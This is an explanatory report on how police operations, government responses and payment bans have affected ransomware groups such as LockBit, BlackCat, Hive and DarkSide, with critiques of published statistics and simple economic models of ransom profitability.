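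## What happens when police attack a ransomware group?

Police can seldom arrest the leaders of a large ransomware group, because many of them live in Russia. Instead, police target what the group needs to make money: its servers, decryption keys, cryptocurrency and reputation, and its members' anonymity. A group can replace some of these much more easily than others.

BlackCat kept operating after it lost servers to police. In December 2023, police from eight countries took over its leak site, and they later released a decryptor. The site was online only intermittently for a while, but the group was still naming victims on 4 March 2024. That was the last day of data in *What To Do Against Ransomware?*, a 2024 evaluation of police operations by Meurs, Hoheisel and colleagues.

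A free decryptor lets victims recover their files without paying the group, but it may help only past victims. The security firm Bitdefender's decryptor for the REvil group's ransomware worked on files encrypted before 13 July 2021. Black Basta kept attacking after a decryptor for its ransomware became available in late 2023, and it may have changed its software.

Seizing a ransom can repay the victim without stopping the group. Investigators recovered the ransom that Maastricht University had paid to Cl0p, and Bitcoin had risen so much by then that the university made a profit. Cl0p carried on, and it also survived the arrest in June 2021 of six people who seem to have been its money launderers.

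In January 2023, police from 13 countries took down Hive's servers, released a decryptor and arrested people. Hive never named another victim. About nine months later, a group called Hunters International had Hive's software, which Hive's operators said they had sold.

### Turning LockBit's site against it

On 20 February 2024 the NCA, the FBI and their partners announced Operation Cronos, an attack on LockBit. The group had extorted more than $500 million since 2020, according to SC Media's *Operation Cronos dismantled LockBit ransomware group by undermining affiliate trust* (2026). Police got inside its systems, seized 34 servers, about 1,000 decryption keys, the source code and the affiliates' control panel, and arrested two affiliates.

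The police also kept LockBit's leak site running and used it to publish information about the group, exposing its affiliates, whom LockBit had promised anonymity. Anyone who had ever logged in now had to assume the police had a record of it. In May the police named the group's administrator as Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian national. Britain, the United States and Australia sanctioned him, and the United States offered up to $10 million for information leading to his arrest or conviction.

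Some of the revelations were about how LockBit treated its victims. In December 2022 an affiliate attacked a children's hospital. LockBit apologised, supplied a free decryptor and said it had expelled the attacker. But according to the National Crime Agency's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned*, the affiliate stayed, built 127 more attacks and collected several ransoms. The agency also found that some victims had paid for decryptors that didn't work and got no help.

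LockBit had a new leak site up before the end of February. In the period to 16 May, LockBit named 154 victims, compared with 268 in the same period a year earlier, according to Intel 471's *Assessing the Disruptions of Ransomware Gangs*. That is a fall of 43%, but at least 48 of the 154 were attacked before the raid, and without them the fall is at least 60%. LockBit also listed victims of other groups, mostly BlackCat, although some BlackCat affiliates may have moved to LockBit and brought their victims with them.

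The National Crime Agency reported an even larger drop in Britain, where monthly LockBit attacks fell by 73%, and said that active affiliates had fallen to 69. The seized records list 194 affiliates, which people often compare with the 69, but the list includes everyone who had used the service up to the raid, and some may have left long before.

### Inside the rebuilt programme

On 7 May 2025, exactly a year after the police named Khoroshev, somebody hacked the panel of LockBit's new affiliate programme and published the database that Gray and colleagues studied. Its records cover 132 days, from 18 December 2024 to 29 April 2025, and show how a large group was faring more than ten months after a police raid.

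The panel had 75 users, who created 1,183 builds of the ransomware. Gray and colleagues counted 156 of these as successful break-ins at companies. After removing duplicates, tests and names they couldn't confirm, they were left with 118 victims, of whom only 18 paid.

| Stage | Number | Share that led to a payment |
|---|---|---|
| Ransomware builds | 1,183 | 1.5% |
| Builds counted as break-ins | 156 | 11.5% |
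| Victims the researchers accepted as real | 118 | 15.3% |
| Victims who negotiated | 81 | 22.2% |
| Victims who paid | 18 | |

The 1.5% makes the attackers look worse than they were, because affiliates often made several builds for one victim.

The 18 ransoms came to $2.46 million. One victim paid about $2.1 million, and the other 17 paid an average of roughly $20,000. The large payment was not in the records, which end while that victim was still negotiating, so the researchers had to find it on the blockchain by working back from LockBit's commission. Without this payment, they would have put the programme's total income at about $350,000.

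### Did the success rate really fall from 54% to 11.5%?

Gray and colleagues calculate from the NCA's figures that 54.1% of break-ins under LockBit's earlier programme led to a payment. They compare this with 11.5% after Operation Cronos and conclude that the share fell by a factor of 4.7.

The two percentages measure different things. The 54.1% is 80 divided by 148. Both are numbers of affiliates in the National Crime Agency's records, but the paper treats them as 80 paying victims out of 148 attacks. Of the 194 affiliates in those records, 148 had built at least one attack, and 119 had negotiated with victims. Thirty-nine of those 119 seem never to have received a ransom, which leaves 80 who did. In total, affiliates built more than 7,000 attacks between June 2022 and February 2024, and at least 2,110 victims negotiated.

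So 54.1% is the share of attacking affiliates who got paid at least once. In the later panel, 10 of the 54 affiliates who created builds got paid, which is 18.5%. On this measure the success rate fell by a factor of about three. (The paper also gives a rate for everyone who registered after 18 December. It prints 10 out of 73 as 4.1%, but the correct figure is 13.7%.)

Even the threefold fall is doubtful, because affiliates in the earlier programme had more time to succeed. If the NCA's affiliate figures cover the same period as its count of attacks, they span about 20 months, while the panel covers little more than four. If each affiliate had an 18.5% chance of getting paid in any period as long as the panel's, about 61% would get paid at least once over 20 months, more than the 54% in the NCA's records. The real figure would be lower, since some affiliates are much better than others and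 many don't stay for 20 months. But the difference in time could explain a good part of the fall.

The NCA did not say how many victims paid before the raid, so its figures don't show how far LockBit's payment rate fell. In the panel, about 22% of the victims who negotiated went on to pay, which was not unusually low for 2025, when Coveware's average across its own cases was 24%. Victims everywhere had become less willing to pay, and those who negotiated with LockBit seem to have behaved much like the rest.

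LockBit's income is better evidence of the damage. The earlier programme averaged about $10 million a month, if its $500 million came in over roughly four years. The later panel brought in less than $600,000 a month, a fall of about 94%. The 17 smaller ransoms averaged a third of the median ransom that Chainalysis found for 2025, which suggests that income fell because most affiliates were attacking small organisations or settling for very little.

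The panel may not cover everything LockBit earned. LockBit's administrator called it a "lite panel" and said the hack had affected only an insignificant part of the business. The group's leak site named 39 organisations during those months, and 10 of them don't match any build in the database. These may have come through another panel, or LockBit may have copied some of them from elsewhere. Thirty-five of the 281 expected victim records are missing, in clusters that suggest somebody deleted them on purpose, and one user account is missing too. If a successful affiliate wiped their own records before the leak, the panel would make LockBit look weaker than it was.

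However, LockBit's business did collapse, even though the figure of 4.7 is wrong. Gray and colleagues also traced payments to LockBit addresses from outside the panel, going back to 2020. Those payments also fell sharply after Operation Cronos, and the new programme barely raised them.

The effect of the raid is harder to separate from the effect of LockBit's lower entry fee. Affiliates paid thousands of dollars to join before the raid, so the success rate could be expected to fall once anyone could join for $777. But if LockBit let beginners in because its better affiliates had left, as Gray and colleagues suspect, any drop the beginners caused is also an effect of the raid.

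### Seventeen cases

LockBit was one group, and the police put unusual effort into it. To look for a wider pattern, Meurs and colleagues studied 12,250 victims that 134 groups had named on leak sites between December 2019 and March 2024. They then ran 670 searches for actions against those groups and interviewed 13 police officers, prosecutors and security experts.

In 12 of the 29 actions they found, the group had already stopped or changed its name, which left 17 in which a group could still react. Arrests and sanctions were especially late. Of the 12 actions that consisted only of arrests or only of sanctions, eight came after the group had gone.

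| Action | Group continued | Group stopped | Group rebranded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak-site takedown, alone or with other measures | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Arrests only | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Decryptor only | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Cryptocurrency freeze only | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sanctions only | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **8** | **7** | **2** |

Five of the eight groups that lost a leak site stopped, compared with two of the nine that faced other measures. Nine of the 13 experts had expected leak-site takedowns to have only symbolic value. The result is encouraging, but the sample is small. If takedowns made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 12% of the time.

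The 17 cases also don't show that the police made any of the groups stop. The researchers tested whether the share of groups that stopped was greater than zero, which is a very low bar because ransomware groups often close for their own reasons. A better test would compare these groups with others of the same size and age that the police left alone. Good matches would be hard to find because police tend to pick groups with many victims and large targets.

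Meurs and colleagues also report that groups which carried on usually named fewer victims afterwards. Across nine before-and-after comparisons, the average fell from 457 victims to 208. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.143), which means that a gap at least this big would appear about one time in seven even if nothing had changed.

The comparison also ignores how long each period lasted. Black Basta did not slow down after its decryptor appeared. It named 382 victims in the roughly 20 months before, or around 19 a month, and 42 in the two months after, or around 20 a month. The total was 89% lower only because the second period was much shorter. For LockBit, the study compares 1,574 victims before Operation Cronos with 19 in the two weeks after it. At its old pace, LockBit would have named only about 30 in those two weeks.

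The paper recommends frequent small operations over occasional large ones. That may be good advice, but none of the 17 cases tests it, because no group faced one approach while a similar group faced the other.

### Where the affiliates go

Closing a ransomware group might not reduce crime if its members go to work for somebody else. *Assessing the Impact of Ransomware Interventions and Countermeasures*, by Smeets, MacColl and colleagues, therefore separates a police operation's effect on one group from its effect on the whole ransomware trade.

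Meurs and colleagues found little of this displacement, but they looked only for groups that came back under a new name, so they would not have counted affiliates who left a closed group for a rival. Even rebranding is hard to classify. They counted Hive as having stopped because they accepted that Hunters International was a separate group, but they also included Hive in their table of rebranded groups.

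Nobody seems to have tracked affiliates systematically from one group to the next, but some clearly do move. When DarkSide and Avaddon closed in 2021, for example, some of their affiliates joined LockBit. An affiliate who moves keeps their skills and any stolen passwords, and loses mainly the old group's software and name.

Annual income is a rough measure of how the ransomware trade as a whole fared after police attacks. Police closed Hive in January 2023, but ransomware income that year more than doubled from 2022, to a record high. Hive's affiliates could move to LockBit or BlackCat, which were both still operating. Police then attacked BlackCat and LockBit within about two months of each other, and income fell by more than a quarter in 2024.

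FinCEN's figures suggest that most of that fall came from the largest ransoms, as one would expect if the police had broken up the groups best able to extort big companies. But victims were also becoming less willing to pay, and 2023 had been an exceptionally good year for the criminals. The timing makes it likely that the police caused some of the fall, but doesn't show how much.

In 2025, claimed attacks reached a record while income stayed level. According to The Record, Chainalysis thinks police action had split the trade into many small operations. Leak-site counts exaggerate the rise in attacks, but they don't suggest that police operations have scared people out of the business. The attackers seem to have kept working and earned less for each attack.

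That is a mixed result for the public. A hospital attacked by a small group still has to rebuild its systems, and if it pays, it may be less likely to get a working decryptor. Closing any one group also achieves less when the trade consists of many small ones.

### The operations of 2026

KillSec is an example of the work involved in closing a smaller group. It had carried out almost 1,000 attacks since 2024, and police say at least half succeeded. It mostly stole data from badly secured cloud storage. Hamburg police said investigations began in several countries in early 2025. On 1 October 2026, Spanish police announced the arrest of the suspected leader, a 16-year-old boy (Reddick, 2026, *Police disrupt KillSec ransomware, arrest suspected teenage leader*). Police raided eight houses in four countries, made two other arrests, and seized five servers and the leak site.

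Arresting the teenagers suspected of leading one ransomware group took authorities from nine countries, according to Eurojust's *Teenagers suspected of leading ransomware group arrested during international operation*. Those suspects were living in Europe, where police could reach them. Police have known Khoroshev's name since 2024 but have not been able to get him into court.

Police can also attack the suppliers that many groups share. In June 2026, the FBI, Europol and others seized the website of AudiA6, a service that laundered ransom payments, and arrested suspects (Palmer, 2026, *Ransomware Crypto Laundering Platform Taken Out by FBI and Europol*). Operation Endgame, the largest effort of this kind, has since May 2024 targeted the malware that criminals use to get into networks. Its first round took down 100 servers and more than 2,000 domains and led to four arrests (S-RM, 2025).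 A second large round in May 2025 targeted seven malware families, including Qakbot and Trickbot, and led to arrest warrants for 20 people. By then Endgame had seized €21.2 million in total, according to ITPro's *It's been a bad week for ransomware operators*.

In June 2026 investigators removed SocGholish, malware linked to EvilCorp, from 15,000 websites (Palmer, 2026, *Operation Endgame Disrupts Network Linked to Major Ransomware Gang*). That month they also restricted access to €41 million ($47 million) in cryptocurrency, equal to about 6% of the ransoms paid in 2025, though some of the money probably came from other crimes.

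The November round hit three more kinds of malware. One of them, Gootloader, hid in fake legal documents on hacked websites. According to the US Justice Department, it infected at least 25,000 computers from 2018 onwards, and criminals used it in attacks on at least 44 American ransomware victims, who lost about $28.8 million (Otto, 2026, *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials*). That is about one known American victim for every 570 infections. Most infections evidently never led to a ransomware attack, or at least not to one that American investigators could connect to Gootloader.

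Attacking suppliers should limit displacement, because an affiliate who moves to a new group still needs a way into networks. But it hasn't visibly reduced attacks yet. The number of victims listed on leak sites reached a record in the third quarter of 2026, just after the June round. Access to networks has also become cheaper since Endgame began, whereas a shortage would have made it more expensive. Prices might have fallen even further without Endgame, though.

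A year after the LockBit raid, Foster, an NCA official, told Computer Weekly that the number of attacks had levelled off but would probably rise again unless police kept up their operations. StealC, a program that steals passwords, shows how quickly suppliers can recover. *European authorities take down SteaIC malware servers for second time this year* (Martin, 2026) reports that police took down its servers in June 2026 and more than 100 new ones in November. Carsten Meywirth, a senior German investigator, argued that criminals who rebuild leave new leads for the police, and investigators did trace the new network to a bulletproof host that the FBI had seized in October. But the November action brought no arrests, charges or cryptocurrency seizures, so whoever rebuilt StealC over the summer may be able to do it again.

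## When do governments treat ransomware as a national security threat?

Police handle most of the ransomware attacks that the authorities hear about, but a few attacks also bring in armed forces, intelligence agencies and diplomats. The best known of these is the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline. It is also the main evidence for the claim that ransomware can grow only up to a point, because criminals who cause enough visible harm provoke a response they can't survive.

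### Colonial Pipeline

Colonial Pipeline delivers about 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast. On 7 May 2021 its staff found a ransom note from DarkSide, a Russian-speaking group that worked through affiliates. The attackers had got in through an old remote-access account that needed only a password. They reached Colonial's business computers, and managers shut down the pipeline themselves in case the malware spread to the equipment that moves the fuel.

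The next day, the company paid about 75 bitcoins, worth $4.4 million according to CyberScoop's *DOJ seizes $2.3 million in cryptocurrency payments from Colonial Pipeline ransomware attack* (2021). The decryptor was so slow that Colonial relied largely on its own backups. The pipeline was down for nearly a week, and petrol stations ran dry, partly because drivers rushed to fill up. The federal government declared an emergency in 17 states, as the law firm Kramer Levin noted. The declaration let lorry drivers work longer hours to deliver fuel.

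On 10 May DarkSide announced that it only wanted money and didn't mean to cause problems for society. It promised to check its affiliates' targets in future. A few days later it told its affiliates that it had lost its servers and some of its money, and was closing because of American pressure. Nobody has publicly taken responsibility for seizing the servers, so DarkSide may have invented the seizure as an excuse to keep its affiliates' earnings.

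Other criminals wanted to distance themselves from ransomware. XSS, a large Russian-language forum, banned ransomware advertising on 13 May, and its rival Exploit followed the next day. The administrator of XSS complained that the Kremlin's spokesman was now having to make excuses to the Americans. But the bans covered only advertisements, so ransomware groups could still use the forums to buy access to hacked networks and meet people. By July a new forum, RAMP, was open to ransomware recruiters.

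On 7 June, American authorities announced that they had seized 63.7 of the bitcoins. Investigators had followed the payment across the public ledger to an address whose private key the FBI held, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Seizes $2.3 Million in Cryptocurrency*. The department did not explain how the FBI got the key. S&P Global's *DOJ recovers majority of Bitcoin ransom from Colonial Pipeline hack* (2021) reported that the seizure was the first success for the department's new ransomware task force.

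The FBI recovered 85% of the bitcoins Colonial had paid, but they were worth only 52% of the ransom's original dollar value because bitcoin's price had fallen by more than a third in a month. The 85% share fits how DarkSide usually divided a large ransom, so the FBI had probably found the affiliate's portion. The operator seems to have kept the other 11.3 bitcoins, worth about $660,000 when Colonial paid.

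### Hospitals that lose their computers

On 14 May 2021, the day Exploit banned ransomware advertising, Conti encrypted the computers of Ireland's public health service. Hospitals across the country cancelled appointments and went back to paper. Conti demanded about $20 million, and the Irish government refused to pay. Six days later the group provided a decryptor for free but still threatened to publish patients' data. Even with the decryptor, the health service took about four months to restore its systems.

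Conti gave up very little by giving away the decryptor, and it carried on for another year. The government had publicly refused to pay, so the decryptor was unlikely to earn anything, and Conti kept the stolen data, which it could still demand money for.

BlackCat's attack on Change Healthcare in February 2024 affected far more people. Change, part of the insurer UnitedHealth, processes claims and prescriptions for much of the American health system. When Change disconnected its computers, pharmacies couldn't check patients' insurance and clinics went unpaid for weeks. UnitedHealth paid a ransom of $22 million in bitcoin.

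The affiliate behind the attack, who used the name notchy, complained on RAMP on 3 March that BlackCat had kept the whole ransom. At the usual rate, BlackCat would have owed notchy $17.6 million. BlackCat's operators then put up a copy of the seizure notice that police had placed on their site in December 2023, blamed the authorities and disappeared. But notchy said he still had the stolen data. In April a group called RansomHub threatened to publish it unless UnitedHealth paid again. The attack cost UnitedHealth about $3.1 billion in 2024, some 140 times the ransom.

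The clearest record of harm to patients comes from London, where Qilin attacked Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for several large hospitals, in June 2024. Qilin reportedly demanded $50 million, and Synnovis did not pay. Hospitals postponed more than 10,000 outpatient appointments and about 1,700 planned procedures. A year later, King's College Hospital said that a patient had died unexpectedly during the disruption and that a long wait for a blood test result was one of the factors.

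This kind of harm is hard to see from outside the hospital, and some of it occurs at other hospitals. During a month-long attack on four American hospitals in 2021, two neighbouring emergency departments had more patients, longer waits and more stroke cases, according to a study summarised by the American Hospital Association. Doctors may never know which of those patients would have done better in a normal month.

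A week without petrol produced a stronger reaction than a death in London, perhaps partly because millions of people could see the fuel shortage as it happened and knew who had caused it. The hospital took a year to establish and announce that the attack had contributed to the death.

### A national emergency in Costa Rica

In April 2022, Conti attacked Costa Rica's finance ministry and then several other public bodies. Tax and customs systems went offline, and importers had to fill in forms by hand. The government refused to pay the $10 million Conti demanded. Rodrigo Chaves declared a national emergency on his first day as president in May and said the country was at war. Conti doubled its demand and urged Costa Ricans to overthrow their government.

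Costa Rica has had no army since 1948 and could do little against Conti directly. The United States offered up to $10 million for information on the group's leaders. Conti began shutting down its public operation later in May, perhaps partly in response to the pressure, but the group was already in trouble. Its chats had leaked, its support for Russia had made victims afraid that paying would break sanctions, and former members had started Black Basta.

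A government can declare an emergency without seeing a threat to the nation. In March 2026 the manager of Foster City, California, started the process of declaring one after ransomware stopped most of the city's services. According to BeyondMachines' *Foster City Declares State of Emergency Following Paralyzing Ransomware Attack* (2026), this gave the city access to outside money and help. The American declaration over Colonial was also a practical measure, since it dealt with fuel deliveries and took no action against DarkSide.

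### The worst attack of 2026

Either of two hospital attacks could be considered the most serious ransomware case of 2026. On 19 February the University of Mississippi Medical Center lost its electronic patient records. It closed its clinics across the state and cancelled elective procedures, but its hospitals and emergency rooms stayed open, according to the Associated Press' *Mississippi hospital system closes all clinics after ransomware attack* (2026). Cybersecurity Dive reported that the clinics stayed shut for more than a week. The attack also affected the network that coordinates the state's hospital transfers, but the network had backup arrangements.

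The Medusa group reportedly claimed the attack and demanded $800,000 (Campus Alert Archive, *Medusa Ransomware Closes 35 UMMC Clinics Statewide for Nine Days, Demands $800K*, 2026). If that is right, the demand for an attack that shut 35 clinics was less than a fifth of what Colonial paid.

The attack on the University Hospital of Guadeloupe in November may have done more harm. Doctors postponed surgery and suspended some cancer treatment (Antoniuk, 2026, *Suspected ransomware attack disrupts cancer treatments, surgeries at Guadeloupe hospital*). The hospital, which was moving to a new building, activated its emergency plan (Le Quotidien du Médecin, *Le CHU de Guadeloupe victime d'une « cyberattaque de grande ampleur »*). Emergency care and dialysis continued. France's cybersecurity agency thinks the attackers used ransomware, but the hospital said it had received no ransom demand (Rees,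 *Data Breach Tracker*).

Mississippi is therefore the most serious case that officials have confirmed as ransomware, though Guadeloupe may turn out to be worse. The first responses to both were mainly police work. The Mississippi Free Press reported that an FBI official told reporters the bureau was "surging resources" to the Mississippi case, and French prosecutors opened a criminal investigation into the Guadeloupe attack. Neither attack led to anything like the American campaign of 2021.

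### Soldiers, rewards and diplomats

That campaign began within weeks of the Colonial attack. The Justice Department told its prosecutors to coordinate ransomware cases through Washington, as they did with terrorism. In June, President Biden gave President Putin a list of 16 kinds of infrastructure that hackers should leave alone. Two weeks later, REvil attacked as many as 1,500 businesses through the software company Kaseya.

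The American armed forces then took part in an operation against REvil. The Washington Post reported that a foreign government had hacked the group's servers and that US Cyber Command diverted traffic from its site in October 2021. REvil's administrator realised that somebody else had the keys to the site, told other criminals that he was being hunted, and left. Cyber Command had also attacked Trickbot, a network of infected computers that ransomware groups used, before the 2020 election. Trickbot's operators recovered and kept it running for more than a year.

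Australia set up a permanent joint operation between its federal police and signals intelligence agency in November 2022, after criminals stole records on 9.7 million people from the health insurer Medibank and published some of them when it refused to pay. In January 2024, about 15 months after the attack, Australia named and sanctioned Aleksandr Ermakov, a Russian it held responsible.

Britain and the United States took even longer to act against Conti. They sanctioned seven members of the linked Trickbot gang in February 2023, 21 months after the attack on Ireland. By then Conti had been closed for most of a year and its members were working elsewhere.

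The United States has also offered up to $10 million each for information on the leaders of DarkSide, Conti and BlackCat. The maximum reward is more than nine years' profit for an operator with an average market share, based on the 2025 figures above. It should make a leader nervous about every colleague who knows his real name. But a colleague has to be willing to betray him, and police can arrest the leader only if he is somewhere they can reach.

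Russia can arrest people whom foreign police cannot reach. On 14 January 2022 its security service, the FSB, raided 25 addresses and detained 14 suspected REvil members, saying it was acting on an American request. An American official said that one of them was responsible for the Colonial Pipeline attack. The raids came eight months after the pipeline shut down. About six weeks later, Russia invaded Ukraine, which ended most of the cooperation. Russian courts later convicted eight of the men, largely over stolen payment cards, and released four of them in 2025 because their time in detention covered their sentences.

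The arrests suggest that diplomatic pressure can work, although Russia may have wanted a concession over Ukraine more than an end to ransomware. They also show that the FSB could find these people when the government had a reason to.

Many countries have tried to organise against ransomware through the Counter Ransomware Initiative. Teo (2025) recalled in *Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the 5th International Counter Ransomware Initiative* that it began in 2021 with just over 30 members, and that American leadership was pivotal in bringing them together. By October 2025 it had 74 members, but Russia, the most important haven for ransomware criminals, does not belong to it. In the Initiative's *Our Shared Vision and Commitment* (2025), members promised to deny these criminals a safe haven.

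The initiative has since grown to 76 countries and organisations. But unlike earlier meetings, its October 2026 summit ended without a published joint statement, according to *Is the Counter Ransomware Initiative Keeping Up With Ransomware?* (Pérez-Alonso, 2026). Members may have made agreements they chose not to publish. Some governments have meanwhile turned to domestic law. Britain plans to ban ransom payments by public bodies and critical infrastructure, according to *UK to enact ransomware payments ban for public sector and critical infrastructure* (Jones, 2026).

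### Does visible harm limit growth?

If a ceiling exists, groups that cause a public crisis should either close or change their behavior. The table includes the cases above and Black Basta's May 2024 attack on Ascension, an American chain of about 140 hospitals.

| Attack | Visible harm | Ransom | What the group did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 (DarkSide) | Fuel shortages | $4.4 million paid | Closed in about a week |
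| Irish health service, 2021 (Conti) | Hospitals without computers nationwide | Refused | Carried on for a year |
| Costa Rica, 2022 (Conti) | Tax and customs systems offline | Refused | Began closing in about a month |
| Change Healthcare, 2024 (BlackCat) | Claims and prescriptions disrupted across the US | $22 million paid | Closed in two weeks |
| Ascension, 2024 (Black Basta) | Ambulances diverted | Not disclosed | Carried on into 2025 |
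| Synnovis, 2024 (Qilin) | Procedures postponed, one death linked to delay | Refused | Became one of the largest groups |

Groups closed soon after three of the six attacks, but only DarkSide's closure fits the theory well. Conti was already falling apart, and BlackCat's operators left with $22 million that they would otherwise have had to share.

DarkSide's operator certainly made a bad bargain. An attack like the one on Colonial is worth the risk to an operator only if

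**commission > added chance of closure × income lost by closing**

The tracing company Elliptic estimated that DarkSide's operator had earned $15.5 million in about nine months, or $1.7 million a month. The operator's commission on Colonial's ransom was less than two weeks' income. If DarkSide could otherwise have continued for another year at that rate, closing would have cost the operator about $20.7 million. The attack made financial sense only if it raised the chance of closure by less than about three percentage points.

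The affiliate's share was about $3.7 million before the FBI took it, and he could join another group if DarkSide closed. Affiliates usually choose the targets, so the people deciding whether to attack a pipeline or a hospital have the least to lose if the operator has to close. An operator can forbid certain targets, but enforcing the ban means giving up its commission and expelling people who bring in money. LockBit was unwilling to do that after the attack on a children's hospital.

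An operator also has less reason to be careful when it doesn't expect to last. BlackCat had told affiliates not to attack hospitals. After police took over its site in December 2023, its administrator lifted the restriction, and American agencies found that health care was the most common sector among the nearly 70 victims it named over about the next ten weeks. The FBI had earlier estimated that BlackCat collected nearly $300 million in ransoms in just under two years. If BlackCat kept a fifth of that, the $22 million from Change equaled about eight months of commission. Taking the money and leaving was probably the better deal for a group that police had already broken into once.

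There is some evidence that criminals worry about a government response. In Black Basta's leaked chats, members discussing Ascension feared that the FBI would have to come after them, and one worried about what would happen if a patient died. They talked about giving the hospitals a free decryptor. But they were still attacking organisations months later, so fear affected how they handled Ascension more than the business as a whole.

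Attacks on health care have continued. Ardent Health Services, which runs 30 American hospitals, had to divert some emergency patients after an attack in November 2023, according to Fortune (2024). According to DysruptionHub's *Ransomware group claims attack on Missouri’s Cedar County Memorial Hospital* (2026), a group called Wallstreet publicly claimed an attack on the small hospital in September 2026, but the hospital had not confirmed that ransomware was involved. Such public claims suggest that groups do not expect attacks on hospitals to provoke a military response.

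The number of attacks also has no visible limit. *Timeline of major 2026 cyberattacks as threats surge* (Stevenson, 2026) cites figures from the insurer Travelers showing that criminals listed 7,561 organisations on leak sites in the first nine months of 2026, about 40% more than a year earlier. Leak-site counts probably exaggerate the growth. Total income has been roughly flat since 2020. The fall in the payment rate explains this more simply than a ceiling would, and it applies to small victims that no government would go to war over.

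Governments can limit what ransomware groups attack when they can arrest the people involved. Many Russian-speaking groups forbid attacks on Russia and most other former Soviet countries, and some, including DarkSide, have written software that checks a computer's language settings and stops if it finds Russian. Criminals have repeatedly broken their own rules against attacking hospitals, but these groups rarely attack Russian organisations.

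## Do payment bans, sanctions and reporting rules shrink the business?

Governments can't arrest most of the people behind ransomware, but all the money comes from victims, and victims have to obey local laws. A government can forbid some victims to pay, which should remove the reward for attacking them. It can sanction particular criminals, which makes it illegal to pay them and scares off the insurers and negotiators who handle ransoms. Or it can let victims pay but make them report it, so that investigators have payments to trace and officials know how much money is leaving the country.

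### Bans on paying

North Carolina was the first American state to ban public bodies from paying ransoms. The state House approved the proposal unanimously after the Colonial Pipeline attack, according to Government Technology. Ward and Smith's *The Extortion Economy* reports that the ban became law in November 2021 as a clause more than 500 pages into the state budget. Public bodies also may not communicate with their attackers. They must instead consult the state's technology department, according to JD Supra's *Not in My Backyard*, and a task force that includes the National Guard can send people to help.

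Florida followed in July 2022 with a narrower law. It appears to let victims talk to attackers. Mondaq's *Florida follows North Carolina in prohibiting state agencies from paying ransoms* notes that this could help victims find out what the attackers took or delay its publication. Victims must report an attack within 12 hours of discovering it, according to Hunton's *Florida enacts law prohibiting state agencies from paying cyber ransoms*.

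On 3 December 2026 the British government said it would ban ransomware payments by the public sector and by operators of critical infrastructure, such as power stations and transport hubs, including private companies (Cabinet Office, *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware*, 2026). The ban would also cover payments to stop criminals publishing stolen data, according to a BBC report cited in *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs* (Zorz, 2026). North Carolina's law may not apply to data theft alone, because it refers to attackers who encrypt data and offer to decrypt it.

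| | North Carolina | Florida | UK plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may not pay | State and local government, public schools, community colleges, the state university | State agencies, counties and municipalities | Public sector and critical infrastructure |
| Penalty for paying | None apparent | None apparent | Fines |
| Exceptions | None | None apparent | None announced |
| Status | Law since 2021 | Law since July 2022 | Planned for the National Security Bill |

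The Home Office's *Ransomware consultation options assessment* (2025) estimates that the British ban would apply to about 12,500 public bodies and 27,000 infrastructure operators, together 1.5% of the country's organisations. The department guessed the second number by taking 1% of all private organisations. The ban may change little in the public sector. Central government money already can't go towards ransoms, and the Home Office assumed in its costings that public bodies never pay. If that assumption is right, the ban will mainly affect infrastructure companies.

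### Why stop a victim from saving itself?

In the earlier example, the manufacturer without backups would lose about $4 million if it refused to pay and $2.86 million if it paid, so paying is clearly better for the company. But its ransom helps to fund attacks on other companies, and its calculation doesn't include their losses.

Suppose criminals attack ten such manufacturers a year. If all ten pay, they lose $28.6 million in total. If a ban makes all ten refuse, they lose $40 million. But if the ban also leads criminals to attack only seven, the total drops to $28 million, slightly less than if all ten had paid. The ban therefore leaves manufacturers better off as a group if it cuts attacks by more than 28.5%. No company can bring about that reduction by refusing on its own, which is the main argument for a legal ban.

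The Home Office wants Britain to have a reputation for not paying ransoms. It expects attacks to fall eventually, because attackers won't spend effort where they earn nothing, but this depends on criminals noticing that victims don't pay. In the meantime, victims bear all the harm of refusing, and they gain nothing from it if attacks don't fall.

### How many victims would have to obey?

A ban can work without perfect obedience. The two-person affiliate team in the earlier accounts spends about $4,400 on each attack, counting its own time, and keeps about $42,900 of a typical ransom after commission and laundering. Its average profit is

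**profit per attack = payment rate × $42,900 − $4,400**

Suppose the team attacks only organisations under a ban, and that 28% of them would have paid without it.

| Would-be payers who obey the ban | Victims who pay | Profit per attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | $7,600 |
| Half | 14% | $1,600 |
| 80% | 5.6% | −$2,000 |
| All | 0% | −$4,400 |

The attacks start losing money when a little under two thirds of would-be payers obey a payment ban. Larger ransoms make the ban harder to enforce. If an attack costs ten times as much but the ransom is $1 million, it stays profitable until 78% obey, and criminals could tolerate many refusals for an occasional secret payment.

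Real attackers also have victims in many countries. Zorz reported that some participants at an early 2025 workshop run by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, argued that Britain probably has only a single-digit percentage of the world's ransomware victims. Suppose 5% of the team's victims are in Britain and the ban applies to a fifth of those. Even if all of them obeyed it, the team's average profit per attack across all countries would fall by only about $120, or 1.6%.

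A loss that small would not make criminals give up ransomware. The ban could still protect hospitals and power stations if criminals learned to avoid them, but several experts doubt that they would. Jamie MacColl, a researcher at RUSI, told The Times that most cybercriminals "are not discerning" and that it would probably take a full ban to get their attention (RUSI, *Businesses banned from paying hackers’ ransoms to target cybercrime*, 2025).

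MacColl may underrate how selective attackers are. They often break in at random, but then look up the victim's revenue and decide whether to go on. A ban could deter them then, before the weeks of work that lead to encryption, as long as they know the victim isn't allowed to pay. A school or hospital is easy to recognise, but a private company that supplies part of the electricity network may not be, and the government will not publish a full list of the infrastructure the ban covers. Martin (2026) reports in *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements* that a spokesperson did not respond when asked how the ban would deter attackers who can't tell whether a victim is covered.

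If attackers can tell which organisations are banned from paying, they may attack others instead. The security analyst Brett Callow warned StateScoop that the American state bans could lead to more attacks on organisations that can still pay. The Home Office considers this a low risk because attacks are opportunistic. But if attackers don't consider who can pay, a ban won't stop them from attacking the organisations it covers, such as hospitals. The more a partial ban protects those organisations, the more likely it is to push attacks onto others.

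### Ruined victims and hidden payments

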